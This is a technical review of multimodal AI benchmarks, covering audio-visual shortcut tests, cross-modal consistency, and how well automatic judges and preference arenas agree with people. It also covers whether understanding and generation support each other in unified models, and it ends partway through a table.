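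The gap is widest on the questions that need long or scattered chains of evidence. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 79.1% of these correctly, up from 73.6% on the level below, but its bottleneck score fell from 29.2% to 12.3%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model can rule out wrong options with only part of the evidence. Marking five scattered moments is also harder than marking one, although people still scored 93.0%.

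A low bottleneck score doesn't prove that a model ignored the evidence, however. A model may use a sound without being able to say when it occurred. Small timing errors also lower the score a lot. If a model's interval for a four-second event has the right length but starts two seconds late, the IoU is only 0.33. The share of Gemini 3.7 Flash's correct answers with poorly located evidence also depends on the threshold. It is 33% if both IoUs must reach 0.3, 48% if they must reach 0.5, and 78% if they must reach 0.7. Hu and colleagues accept that these figures are not direct evidence of guessing.

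MiMo-V2.5's results support this reply. Its accuracy was 30 points lower without the sound, so, luck aside, it needed the sound to answer correctly on at least 30% of the questions. But it answered correctly and reached an IoU of 0.5 for both modalities on only 21.5% of the questions. The sound therefore helped the model on some questions where it failed to locate all the evidence well. The sound also provided useful information beyond the words, since the model's accuracy was eight points lower, at 48.7%, when a timestamped transcript replaced the sound.

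Accurate timestamps don't prove that a model used the evidence either, because it could choose an answer first and then look for a moment that fits. Gemini 3.7 Flash located both kinds of evidence well but still answered wrongly on 5.8% of the questions.

Failure to find or recognise the evidence seems to explain many wrong answers. When Hu and colleagues gave models the marked times and a description of the evidence, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 81.6% for MiMo-V2.5 and from 58.2% to 85.1% for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. But the descriptions include some of what the model would otherwise have to see or hear for itself, so this test can't separate failures to find the right moment from failures to understand it.

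The human scores should also be read with caution. The experts could pause and replay the videos, while the models received one frame per second. Among the experts' correct answers, the lower IoU averaged 0.97. A one-second error at one end of a ten-second event would reduce it to 0.9, so the experts agreed almost perfectly with the annotators about where events begin and end, which is surprising because they had no part in the annotation. Models are clearly worse at locating evidence, but the 59-point gap in the bottleneck score may overstate how much worse they are at using it.

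### Swapping the picture or the sound

A model's own account of its evidence may be wrong, so a more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Ma and Lin (2026) do this in *Seeing What Should Be Heard* with their Factorized Modality Diagnostic. They take two real clips that share a question but have different answers, and pair each clip's image with each clip's audio, giving four combinations.

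For every combination, they calculate a margin, which is the log-probability the model gives to the first clip's answer minus the log-probability it gives to the second clip's answer. In the invented example below, the question is "Is there a cello sound?" The first clip has the image and sound of a cello, and the second has the image and sound of a trumpet. A positive margin means the model prefers "yes".

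| Image | Audio | Margin | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cello | Cello | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Cello | Trumpet | 1 | Yes | No |
| Trumpet | Cello | −1 | No | Yes |
| Trumpet | Trumpet | −4 | No | No |

The audio effect is the average change in the margin when only the audio changes, and the image effect is the average change when only the image changes. Let $m_{op}$ be the margin for the first clip's own image with its partner's audio, and so on:

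$$E_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m_{oo}-m_{op})+(m_{po}-m_{pp})\big], \qquad E_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m_{oo}-m_{po})+(m_{op}-m_{pp})\big]$$

The Shortcut Index is the image's share of the total:

$$\text{Shortcut Index} = \frac{|E_V|}{|E_A|+|E_V|}$$

For a question about sound, the index should be 0. In the example, the audio effect is 3 and the image effect is 5, so the index is 5/(3 + 5), or 0.625. An ordinary benchmark would include only the two natural clips, so the model would get full marks. But it gets both swapped clips wrong because its answer follows the picture.

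Ma and Lin tested real models on 65 questions about sound from MUSIC-AVQA, a dataset of questions about musical performances. The index was 0.48 for Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.50 for HumanOmniV2 and 0.55 for MiniCPM-o-2.6. HumanOmniV2 is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni that other researchers trained further, while MiniCPM-o-2.6 belongs to a different model family. With other prompts and training stages, the index ranged from 0.42 to 0.57. The picture therefore influenced answers about sound roughly as much as the sound did. The index does vary with the type of question. On questions about the picture, where it should be 1, it was between 0.72 and 0.80 for these three models.

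Relying on the picture also leads to mistakes in natural clips, whenever a cellist is on stage and not playing. The habit is arguably still sensible, because a visible cello does make a cello sound more likely, and the swapped clips break a pattern that holds in most training data. A more serious limitation is that the test covers only yes-or-no questions about music and fairly small, older models, so the figure of one half may not apply to current leading models or to other kinds of sound.

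Ma and Lin also showed that a large change in how a model uses evidence can produce only a modest change in ordinary accuracy. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-Omni on swapped clips, where the correct answer always matched the modality the question was about. On 128 new questions about sound, the index fell from 0.56 to 0.22. On the original 65 questions, the index fell by a similar amount, but accuracy on natural clips rose only from 64% to 72%.

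### False premises and conflicting clips

A test can also create a conflict by changing the question instead of the clip. In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built IMAVB from 500 film clips of one to five minutes. Each clip has a question about something visible and one about something audible, and each question has a version with one false detail. For example, one question describes a man facing a younger man in a maroon polo shirt and asks for the colour of a woman's dress. The false version calls the shirt blue. The model can choose one of four colours, or say that a visual or an audio detail in the question is incorrect.

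| Model | True premise, visual | True premise, audio | False visual detail | False audio detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVinci | 75.4 | 71.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4 | 69.0 | 16.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 | 46.6 | 72.8 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 53.8 | 94.0 | 48.6 |

Seven of the eight open models behaved like the first two in the table. They answered most ordinary questions correctly but rejected no more than 16.2% of the false visual details and 6.6% of the false audio details. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Omni rejected many more false details but also many true premises, which lowered their accuracy on ordinary questions. A benchmark that included only false premises would reward a model for rejecting everything.

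The order of the options explains some of the failures with sound. Video-SALMONN-2 never chose "audio detail incorrect" when that option came last, but detected 15.9% of the false audio details when Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the options. Visual input can also make false audio details harder to detect. Qwen3-Omni detected 14.4 percentage points more of them when it received only the sound.

A model that accepts a false detail may still have used the clip. For example, a model that answers "red" to the question about the dress may well have seen the dress but failed to check the shirt. Nguyen and colleagues argue that models often register the mismatch but don't act on it. They trained simple classifiers to tell true premises from false ones using a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally before answering.

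Some of these differences could come from the wording of the questions, so the team removed what the text alone could predict. The classifiers were then right 77% to 81% of the time for visual details and 65% to 70% for audio details. These ranges exclude one model whose near-perfect scores the team considered uninformative. Two-thirds of the premises were true, so always choosing "true" would be right 67% of the time. The evidence for unused knowledge is therefore fairly good for vision but very weak for sound.

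*AVI-Bench* has two tasks, of 250 items each, that test conflicts between sound and picture. In one, the sound may lead a model to report something that isn't visible, and in the other, the picture may lead it to report a sound that isn't there. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.4% and 80.8%, compared with 97.0% and 99.5% for people. Each item has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. If the model guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer, its scores correspond to knowing about 73% and 62% of the answers.

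A model can score well on such a task while relying heavily on the picture. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 77.6% on the task about absent sounds, although its Shortcut Index was close to one half. The two results come from different clips, so they don't contradict each other. But a swap shows how much the picture shifts the answer, even when the shift is too small to cause an error.

### The same content in another modality

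If a model can answer a question from text but not from a recording of the same words, its difficulty is with processing the recording, not with reasoning. *Omni×R* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland, presents each of 1,400 written exam questions in four forms: text, a picture of the text, speech, and a video that shows the text a few words at a time. It also includes a smaller set made from 100 real teaching videos. The table gives the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model of 2024, when it answered directly and when it first had to transcribe the question.

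| Form of the question | Converted questions, direct | Converted questions, transcribed first | Real videos, direct | Real videos, transcribed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 77.5 | – | 86 | – |
| Image | 57.3 | 73.5 | 78 | 79 |
| Audio | 56.6 | 69.9 | 71 | 55 |
| Video | 36.3 | 48.6 | 64 | 71 |

On the converted questions, transcription recovered most of the loss for images and audio. The model could evidently read or hear many of these questions and could reason about them, but often failed to do both at once. On the real material, transcription improved results for video, made almost no difference for images, and made results much worse for audio. Failure to combine perception with reasoning therefore can't explain all the differences between modalities.

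Such inconsistency also occurs between text and images alone. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) reports it in 15 models, even after accounting for errors in reading the text. The degree of inconsistency varies widely between models.

*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to natural sounds and scenes. A barking dog, for example, can appear as a picture, a recording or the words "dog barking". Each of the 10,220 items has six versions, one for each way of putting the context in one modality and the four options in another, which makes 61,320 questions in all. The tasks range from recognising objects to counting events and identifying singers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model tested.

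| Context | Options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Visual | 79.8 | 91.8 |
| Audio | Visual | 58.9 | 91.5 |
| Visual | Text | 88.6 | 95.6 |
| Visual | Audio | 60.8 | 86.4 |
| Text | Audio | 64.4 | 91.1 |
| Audio | Text | 71.0 | 92.4 |

A comparison of audio with text has to keep the rest of the question the same. Gemini's score drops by 21 points when audio replaces text as the context for visual options, and by 28 when audio replaces text in the options for a visual context. Wang and colleagues (2026) summarize the drop as more than 20 points on average, which matches these results. The project page, *XModBench* (2026), lists a gap of 49 points, but this appears to be the sum of the two drops, which average about 24. People score about five points lower on average with audio in the same comparisons, so the audio versions are slightly harder in themselves, but not nearly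 enough to explain the model's drop.

Scores also depend on the direction of the match. Gemini scored nine points higher when it matched a picture to the right words than when it matched words to the right picture. Wang and colleagues attribute such differences to training, which includes many more questions about pictures with written answers than written questions with pictures as answers.

The six versions aren't always equivalent for a model, even if they are for people. In one task, a picture or a stereo recording presents instruments in order from left to right, and the model chooses the written description that matches. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly for 95% of the pictures but only 29% of the recordings, when random guessing would get 25%. If a system merges the two stereo channels before the model receives them, the recording no longer contains the answer. When the answer options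 are recordings, the model must also keep four of them apart, which may be harder than comparing four short phrases.

This method tests what a model can do with each modality alone, so it can't show which one the model used when it had both. But it can help explain the results of the swaps. In XModBench, Qwen2.5-Omni matched instruments to their names correctly 92% of the time from pictures and 69% from recordings. In ordinary clips, picture and sound usually agree, so training that rewards only correct answers will favour the more reliable source. A model trained this way could easily learn to answer questions about an instrument's sound by looking at the instrument.

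## Do automatic scores of generated media agree with people?

Automatic scores often agree with people when ranking very different systems, but much less often when comparing two clips. In one test on video with sound, the clip that people preferred got the higher score between 50% and 57% of the time, depending on which of seven common metrics was used. Guessing would give 50%. Judge models trained on human preferences agree with people more often than this, but still much less often than people agree with one another.

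### Ranking systems and choosing between clips

Hua and colleagues report that VABench's scores correlate strongly with human ratings. Six professional evaluators rated videos from three systems on meaning, synchronisation and realism. The team then compared each system's win rate based on those ratings with its win rate based on the benchmark's scores.

Each correlation is therefore calculated from three points, one for each system. The systems differed widely, getting 80%, 67% and 56% of the details right on VABench's own questions about sound. Even if the scores and the ratings were unrelated, three points would give a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven.

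Yang and colleagues validated AVBench in a similar way, with four experts and four systems, and report correlations of 0.80 to 0.98 for six of its measures. With only four systems, chance would produce a correlation above 0.9 about one time in 20. Chance is unlikely to explain all six results, but they show only that AVBench can put four systems in roughly the right order.

Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *VA-Judger*, test scorers on a harder task, which is to predict which of two clips made from the same prompt people prefer. Their test set has 1,150 pairs. In 400 pairs, the clips differ clearly in quality. In another 250, the same model made both clips. The remaining 500 compare clips from commercial models such as Veo 3.1 and Sora 2, which the team kept out of its judge's training data. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each scorer chose the same clip as people.

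| Scorer | Clear gap | Same model | Commercial models | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobox (sound quality) | 58.5 | 50.0 | 44.0 | 50.4 |
| SynchFormer (timing) | 61.5 | 46.8 | 48.2 | 52.5 |
| JavisScore (sound and picture) | 60.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 57.0 |
| CLAP (text and sound) | 51.3 | 52.0 | 66.2 | 57.9 |
| Seven metrics combined | 67.0 | 58.0 | 52.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni, no extra training | 63.3 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 57.8 |
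| VA-Judger | 76.3 | 66.0 | 63.4 | 68.4 |

With 1,150 pairs, the margin of error is about three points either way, so the overall results for Audiobox and SynchFormer are indistinguishable from guessing. The combined score standardises seven metrics and averages them with equal weights. It helps on the clear pairs but hardly at all on the commercial models. (CLAP, an encoder for text and sound, isn't one of the seven.)

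On the commercial pairs, people usually preferred the clip that Audiobox rated lower for production quality. The rating matched their choices only 36.2% of the time. Audiobox's rating of production complexity matched people's choices on 50.9% of all pairs, close to chance, so this result doesn't support VABench's practice of subtracting complexity from the sound score.

Some of these metrics measure only one property, so perfect agreement with people would be surprising. A person may reasonably prefer a clip with slightly late sound if the other clip shows the wrong event. The low figures show that a better SynchFormer score does little to predict which clip people will like, but SynchFormer may still measure timing well.

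### Why a metric can pass one test and fail the other

Averaging explains much of the difference between the two kinds of evidence. Suppose a metric gives system A's clips an average score of 0.30 and system B's clips 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.10 among each system's clips. Also suppose that people prefer A's clip for 80% of prompts, and that the metric's variation around each average is unrelated to what people like.

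Over 100 prompts, the metric's average will favour A more than 99.9% of the time. For a single prompt, however, it will give A's clip the higher score only 64% of the time. The metric and people will then choose the same clip with probability

$$0.64 \times 0.80 + 0.36 \times 0.20 \approx 0.58.$$

The metric would almost certainly rank the two systems correctly in a study that compared them overall, but it would agree with people on 58% of single pairs of clips. If both clips came from system A, agreement would fall to 50%.

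Such a metric is still useful for comparing systems over many prompts, provided its errors average out. They won't if it consistently scores one system's style too highly. The metric is a poor guide to which of a model's outputs to keep, or to whether a particular edit succeeded.

### Judges trained on human preferences

Huang and colleagues trained a judge, also called VA-Judger, from Qwen3-Omni. They first taught it to compare clips on five criteria, using Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers on easy pairs. For harder pairs, people chose the better clip and named the criteria that decided their choice. The team then trained the judge only on Gemini answers that matched both the human choice and the criteria behind it.

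In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the judge received half of its reward for choosing the clip that annotators preferred and half for scoring that clip higher on the criteria they had named. For example, if an annotator preferred a clip for its sound and timing, a judge that chose this clip but scored it higher only on sound would receive 0.75 out of 1.

The training raised agreement with people from 57.8% to 68.4%. The gain on unfamiliar models is less certain, because CLAP alone scored slightly higher there, at 66.2% against VA-Judger's 63.4%. The table also doesn't include a strong general-purpose judge. In separate pilot studies of 200 pairs each, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 80% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones, but because those pairs were different, we can't tell whether VA-Judger is better than Gemini.

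An automatic judge can't be expected to agree with people more than people agree with each other. *AVC-Reward* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares these two levels of agreement on a narrower question, how well sound and picture fit together. Three annotators scored each of 706 clips, most of them generated, on whether the sound and picture convey the same story, whether events coincide, and whether details such as materials and lip shapes match. The last column of the table covers only pairs whose human scores differ by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

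| Scorer | Agreement on all pairs | Agreement on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DeSync | 52.1 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 | 61.6 |
| JavisScore | 55.4 | 61.1 |
| AVBench's sound-and-picture evaluator | 56.2 | 66.4 |
| AV-Align | 57.7 | 67.4 |
| AVC-Reward | 58.6 | 72.8 |
| People | 75.6 | 92.0 |

Wu and colleagues trained AVC-Reward, a judge, on model-written reasoning and human annotations. It lists the events in the sound and the picture separately, looks for evidence of each event in the other modality, and marks sounds with no visible source. It then assesses whether each of those sounds could plausibly come from off screen. It could therefore accept the unseen dog in the kitchen clip, which embedding scores tend to penalise.

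Over all pairs, though, AVC-Reward gets only about a third of the way from chance to human agreement, and the much simpler AV-Align does nearly as well. AVC-Reward leads more clearly when the human scores are far apart. The overall results resemble those from VA-Judger's test set, but the two studies aren't fully independent because their teams share two members.

Yang and colleagues found that AVBench's evaluator was right 98.2% of the time on real clips with artificial faults, such as a shifted soundtrack, while ImageBind was right 49.9% of the time. On Wu and colleagues' mostly generated clips, AVBench's evaluator agreed with people on only 56.2% of pairs. Detecting an artificial fault is easier than ranking two clips, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the size of the drop suggests that generated videos go wrong in ways that the artificial faults don't cover.

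Agreement can be much higher when the judge is given a specific question. Liu and colleagues trained Unison-Judge on 8,000 labelled samples to score answers and pictures in their suite Unison. Training raised its average agreement with people from 0.770 to 0.887. Most of that gain came from tasks in which a drawing should help the tested model reason, where agreement rose from 0.524 to 0.863.

Unison-Judge's lead over Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 0.884, is negligible on 231 samples. Its practical advantage is that it is not one of the models under test, whereas Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 would have had to grade its own outputs.

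### How GenEval drifted away from people

Good agreement doesn't necessarily last. GenEval's scoring matched human judgement on 83% of images when it came out in 2023. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight image models and more than 23,000 human annotations. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority decided. The table gives the percentage of images that passed for seven of the models, roughly from oldest to newest.

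| Model | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of human scores for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points below them for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Gemini ranked third on GenEval but first among people. Papers often report improvements of two or three points on GenEval, which are much smaller than the 17.7-point error for Gemini.

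Kamath and colleagues use the term "benchmark drift" for the problem that arises when models start producing different images but the detector that scores them stays the same. GenEval's object detector was trained on COCO, an older collection of photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When a newer model drew a dining table differently, the detector labelled it a bench and GenEval marked the image as incorrect.

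An audit in *EPIC* (2026), a paper on a method for controlling image generation, supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 examined 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 of them correct. The audit relied on a model's judgment instead of people's. It also left out the images that GenEval had passed, so it can't show how often GenEval is too lenient.

The drift also hid that GenEval had become too easy. When the models received expanded versions of the prompts, people judged 96.7% of Gemini's images correct. GenEval 2 therefore has 800 harder prompts, each with three to ten elements to get right. "A blue sheep playing with three pigs" has five: two kinds of animal, a colour, a number and an action. On a sample that people judged, the best model got every element right for only 35.8% of prompts.

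The new scoring method, Soft-TIFA, uses a vision-language model to check each element separately, then combines the model's confidence in the answers. An arithmetic mean gives partial credit, while a geometric mean falls sharply if any element is missing. If the model has full confidence in three elements and 1% confidence in a fourth, the arithmetic mean is 0.75 and the geometric mean is 0.32.

Kamath and colleagues measured how well such scores separate images that people accept from those they reject. Given a random accepted image and a random rejected one, Soft-TIFA scores the accepted image higher 94.5% of the time. A method that asks one question about the whole prompt does so 92.4% of the time with the same underlying model. The single-question method's estimates also tended to move away from human judgement as image models improved, while Soft-TIFA's stayed close. Soft-TIFA's smaller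 questions may be less sensitive to changes in style, but Kamath and colleagues don't guarantee that their benchmark will avoid drift.

### Where judge models go wrong

Judge models differ in accuracy on the same material. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tests them on pairs of outputs from four tasks: making images from text, editing images, mixing text and images in one answer, and reasoning about images. Across the four tasks, GPT-4o chose the better output 59.7% of the time and an open judge model 64.6%, according to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026). GPT-4o is also the judge in WISE, so small differences between WISE scores are not very reliable.

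The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) reports that automatic judges' agreement with people ranged from 54% to 83% on edits to text in a picture, depending on the judge, and from 49% to 72% on general edits from the Emu-Edit set. A misspelt word is easier to detect than an unwanted change to the background, and editing benchmarks depend on detecting both.

A common fault of automatic judges is approving nearly everything. Yang and colleagues found that general-purpose models tend to answer "yes" when asked whether sound, picture and text match. Qwen2-Audio answered only 25.0% of their sound-and-text items correctly. A judge with this bias could give a good clip and a slightly faulty one the same score.

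*MJ-Bench*, which tests judges of generated images, found that vision-language models give more accurate and stable feedback in words than on numerical scales. *DynEval* (2026) gives examples in which EvalMuse, a scorer trained on 40,000 human ratings, fails at negation and counting. Those examples come from the makers of a rival scorer, so they show that these failures occur but not how often. A judge that fails at negation could easily pass a video of a kitchen with a dog when the prompt asked for no dog.

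It is less clear whether judge models favour outputs from their own family. GPT-5 judged the answers to FysicsWorld's open questions and also had the highest accuracy on them, but two unified models in UmniBench did not score their own pictures higher than an outside judge did. Testers can reduce the risk of bias by using a second judge. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) evaluates image models, including one from Alibaba's Qwen family, with GenEval 2's official Qwen judge, then repeats the same questions with InternVL3.5, a judge from another developer.

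Tests of judges can also leak into the judges' training data. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench, which tests judges on written answers about pictures, also appear in a popular training set. Judges trained on that set scored 80% on the shared pairs, against 60% to 64% for models not trained on them, but had no lead on the other pairs.

Most models that predict human preferences concentrate on text and images rather than video and sound, as Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Omni-Reward*. They also object to treating preference as one fixed ranking, because people want different things from the same output. Their benchmark lets annotators state their criteria in their own words.

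### Preference arenas

A preference arena lets members of the public enter their own prompts and vote blind between two models' outputs. The arena then turns thousands of votes into a rating for each model, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every model $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the rating on the Elo scale, which is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant. The fitted strengths are those that make the recorded votes most likely. Two models that were never paired in a vote can still be compared if both were paired with the same opponents.

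Only the gap between two ratings is meaningful. A lead of 20 points corresponds to winning 53% of comparisons, 200 points to 76% and 400 to 91%. It takes nearly 1,200 direct votes between two models to distinguish a 20-point lead from a tie with 95% confidence, so the order of neighbouring models on a leaderboard may mean very little.

Huang and colleagues used VA-Judger to train the video model LTX-2, then ran a human study comparing the result with the original LTX-2 and with a version trained using automatic metrics. Twenty adults chose the best of the three videos for each of 200 prompts. The version trained with VA-Judger received 62.3% of the votes, the metric-trained version 27.6% and the original 10.1%.

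If these shares are proportional to the models' strengths, the winner would beat the metric-trained version in $62.3/(62.3+27.6) = 69\%$ of direct comparisons, a lead of 141 points. The metric-trained version would lead the original by 175 points. The formula places all models on a single scale, so the winner must lead the original by the sum, 316 points. Real preferences may not fit a single scale, for example if people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

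In the same experiment, the metric-trained version had the best DeSync score, 0.23, because DeSync was part of its training reward. The version that people preferred scored 0.59, worse than the untrained model's 0.43. Either the voters didn't notice the timing errors DeSync measures, or they cared more about other things.

Ratings also depend on what people ask for. Suppose model A beats model B on 70% of prompts for speech and 40% of prompts for music. If 80% of the prompts are for speech, A wins 64% of the votes and leads by 100 rating points. If 80% are for music, A wins 46% and trails by 28 points.

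Voters don't normally check an output against a list of requirements. Someone who doesn't know that Einstein played the violin may vote for an attractive picture of a piano. A voter may choose the prettier kitchen video without noticing that the dog is in the frame, or prefer an edit that has subtly changed the child's face. Anyone who watches with the sound off can't judge the bark.

A single vote also mixes accuracy with appearance. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by asking annotators separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether it was well made. An arena could do the same, but each vote would take longer, and voters would still need to know the right answer.

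## Does skill at understanding carry over to generation, and the reverse?

Understanding and generation support each other only in some models and on some tasks, so a high score on one poorly predicts the score on the other. Image models usually draw better after working out in words what to draw. They usually answer questions worse if they draw first, although drawing helps on some spatial tasks. Training on one skill can strengthen or weaken the other.

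### What supporters of unified models expect

*UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." *RealUnify* (Shi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes mutual support between understanding and generation as the most compelling promise of unified models. The hope is that knowledge and reasoning will guide the pictures a model makes, and that making pictures will help it reason.

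Understanding and generation could support each other in several ways. A model might use one skill as a step in the other, as coupled tasks require. Training on one might improve the other through the parts of the network they share. Knowledge might also transfer, so that a model that learns from text that violins have four strings draws them with four.

Understanding and generation may also conflict. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) points out that generation requires fine detail, while a compact summary of the content is generally enough for understanding. A network that has to provide both the detail and the summary may do one of them less well.

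### Working out the answer before drawing

RealUnify has 1,000 items: 600 in which understanding should help generation, and 400 in which generation should help understanding. Shi and colleagues tested 12 unified models and six specialist models.

A typical generation item might ask for a picture of as many apples as remain when someone eats three of seven. In the direct test, the model draws at once. In the stepwise test, it first solves the problem in text and then draws from its own answer. Comparing the two scores helps to locate the problem:

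| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Direct score is high and steps add little | The model already combines the skills |
| Steps raise the score | The model has knowledge that it doesn't use when it draws directly |
| Steps lower the score | The intermediate output loses or distorts information |
| Both scores are low | At least one of the skills is too weak |

On the generation items, steps raised the scores of all 11 open models, but the median gain was only 2.6 points. BAGEL improved most, from 32.7% to 47.7%. Its score rose from 46% to 74% on world knowledge and from 7% to 40% on drawing what a piece of code describes. When human experts scored BAGEL, its result also rose, from 31.5% to 44.2%, so the judge model's errors don't explain the improvement.

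The skills can be in separate models, however. When Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the answers and GPT-Image-1 drew them, the pair scored 72.7%. The best unified model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, scored 63.0% in the direct test, but Shi and colleagues didn't test it in steps.

*ROVER* (Liang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) also found that reasoning in text helps generation. On the benchmark's 908 image tasks, BAGEL's score for how well its pictures matched the intended result rose from 40.5 to 52.7 when it reasoned first. On logic and mathematics, though, the score fell from 27.1 to 20.8.

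Liang and colleagues conclude that a combination of separate models can't match this kind of reasoning. But they tested only one such combination, in which GPT-4o rewrote prompts for the image model FLUX.1 Kontext. RealUnify tested a stronger pair, which beat every unified model.

*Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for a single model. It compares a unified model and a two-model pipeline that share the same starting model and training data. The unified model did better on image edits that require reasoning. Unification may therefore help when the components are equally strong, but stronger separate models can still outperform a unified one.

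### Drawing before answering

On RealUnify's understanding items, models answer questions about shuffled images, mazes, maps, small details and figures that change step by step. In the stepwise test, a model first draws a picture, such as the shuffled image put back in order, and then uses it to answer. All eight models that could do this scored 0.2 to 9.5 points lower than when they answered directly.

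Shi and colleagues suggest that models rely on their understanding in the direct test and neglect generation. A simpler explanation is that the drawings lose information. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.8% directly but 31.8% with drawings by GPT-Image-1. On questions about small details, its score fell from 73% to 21%. Shuffled images were an exception to the average result, as six of the eight unified models did better on them after drawing.

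ROVER shows small gains instead. On its 404 questions about physical processes, perception, and logic or mathematics, all five models tested with and without drawings scored higher overall with them, by 0.6 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is about 11 questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on physical and perceptual questions but fell from 32.6% to 30.4% on logic and mathematics.

Liang and colleagues also gave the drawings to another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its accuracy rose by 3.5 points on physical questions and 3.8 on perception but fell by 1.4 on logic. A rough picture of where an object will land may be good enough, but auxiliary lines in geometry have to be exact. Drawing quality also mattered in Uni-MMMU.

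### Comparing a unified model with its starting point

UniG2U-Bench has 3,000 questions in 30 subtasks, and Wen and colleagues tested 35 systems on it. They compared each unified model with an understanding-only model, where possible the one its developers had started from. Two differences separate the possible effects:

$$D_{\text{training}} = \text{unified model, direct} - \text{understanding-only model}$$

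$$D_{\text{drawing}} = \text{unified model, drawing first} - \text{unified model, direct}$$

The paper's main results use a second definition of the drawing difference, measured against the understanding-only model. This definition mixes the two effects. The table separates them for the seven models with both scores.

| Unified model | Understanding-only model | Direct | Drawing first | Training difference | Drawing difference |
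|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 33.4 | 35.8 | 36.1 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| OmniGen2 | 34.5 | 32.0 | 31.9 | −2.5 | −0.1 |
| OneCAT | 34.5 | 31.2 | 28.8 | −3.3 | −2.4 |
| MIO | 23.7 | 20.7 | 19.0 | −3.0 | −1.7 |
| ILLUME+ | 33.4 | 29.5 | 27.1 | −3.8 | −2.4 |
| Show-o2 | 33.4 | 31.6 | 26.6 | −1.8 | −5.0 |
| Ovis-U1 | 32.4 | 32.2 | 24.2 | −0.2 | −8.0 |

Across all 17 unified models in the main direct comparison, 13 scored lower than their understanding-only counterparts and four scored higher. (Two of the 13, JavisGPT and TokenFlow-XL, have identical scores in every category, which looks like a copying mistake.)

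Wen and colleagues describe the pairing as strict, but it controls poorly for training data. Developers usually train a unified model on more understanding data as well as on generation data, so the comparison mixes the effects of the two. Some models also had no suitable counterpart. BAGEL was built from a text-only language model, so they compared it with LLaVA-OneVision. The two models have different training histories, so BAGEL's gain can't be attributed to generation training.

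Some of the paired models may also differ in size. Wen and colleagues compared OmniGen2 with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, but Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TorchUMM*, say OmniGen2 was built from the 3-billion version. Compared with that version, OmniGen2 scores 0.4 points lower, rather than 2.5.

Four other models help estimate the measurement error, because their developers left the understanding part unchanged and their direct scores should equal those of the original model. Their scores were 0.5 to 1.7 points lower, which Wen and colleagues attribute to details such as software versions and image processing. Differences of this size between other pairs therefore mean little.

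Wen and colleagues report gains on spatial tasks, visual illusions and problems that take several rounds. The spatial gains were the most consistent, with six of the seven models in the table doing better on multi-step spatial reasoning after drawing. Results on mazes varied much more. BAGEL rose from 2.1% to 28.1%, while Ovis-U1 fell from 13.4% to 0.3%. On such puzzles, the drawing test also lets the model decide one step at a time, so some of BAGEL's gain may come from the smaller steps rather than the pictures.

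The results on illusions are mixed too. On two tasks that require finding a hidden shape, BAGEL scored 2% and 18% without drawing, compared with 6% and 18% for LLaVA-OneVision. After drawing, UniVideo scored 18% and 36%, compared with 5% and 10% for its understanding-only counterpart.

### Training on one skill or both

A cleaner way to test transfer is to train the same starting model with and without the second skill. Wu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, without adding a pretrained vision encoder. They trained separate versions on understanding alone, generation alone, and both.

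They also varied how much of the network the two skills share. In the table, the "one skill" entries are the understanding-only version's understanding scores and the generation-only version's generation scores.

| Design | Training | Reading text in images | Visual detail and space | GenEval 2 | Predicted human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
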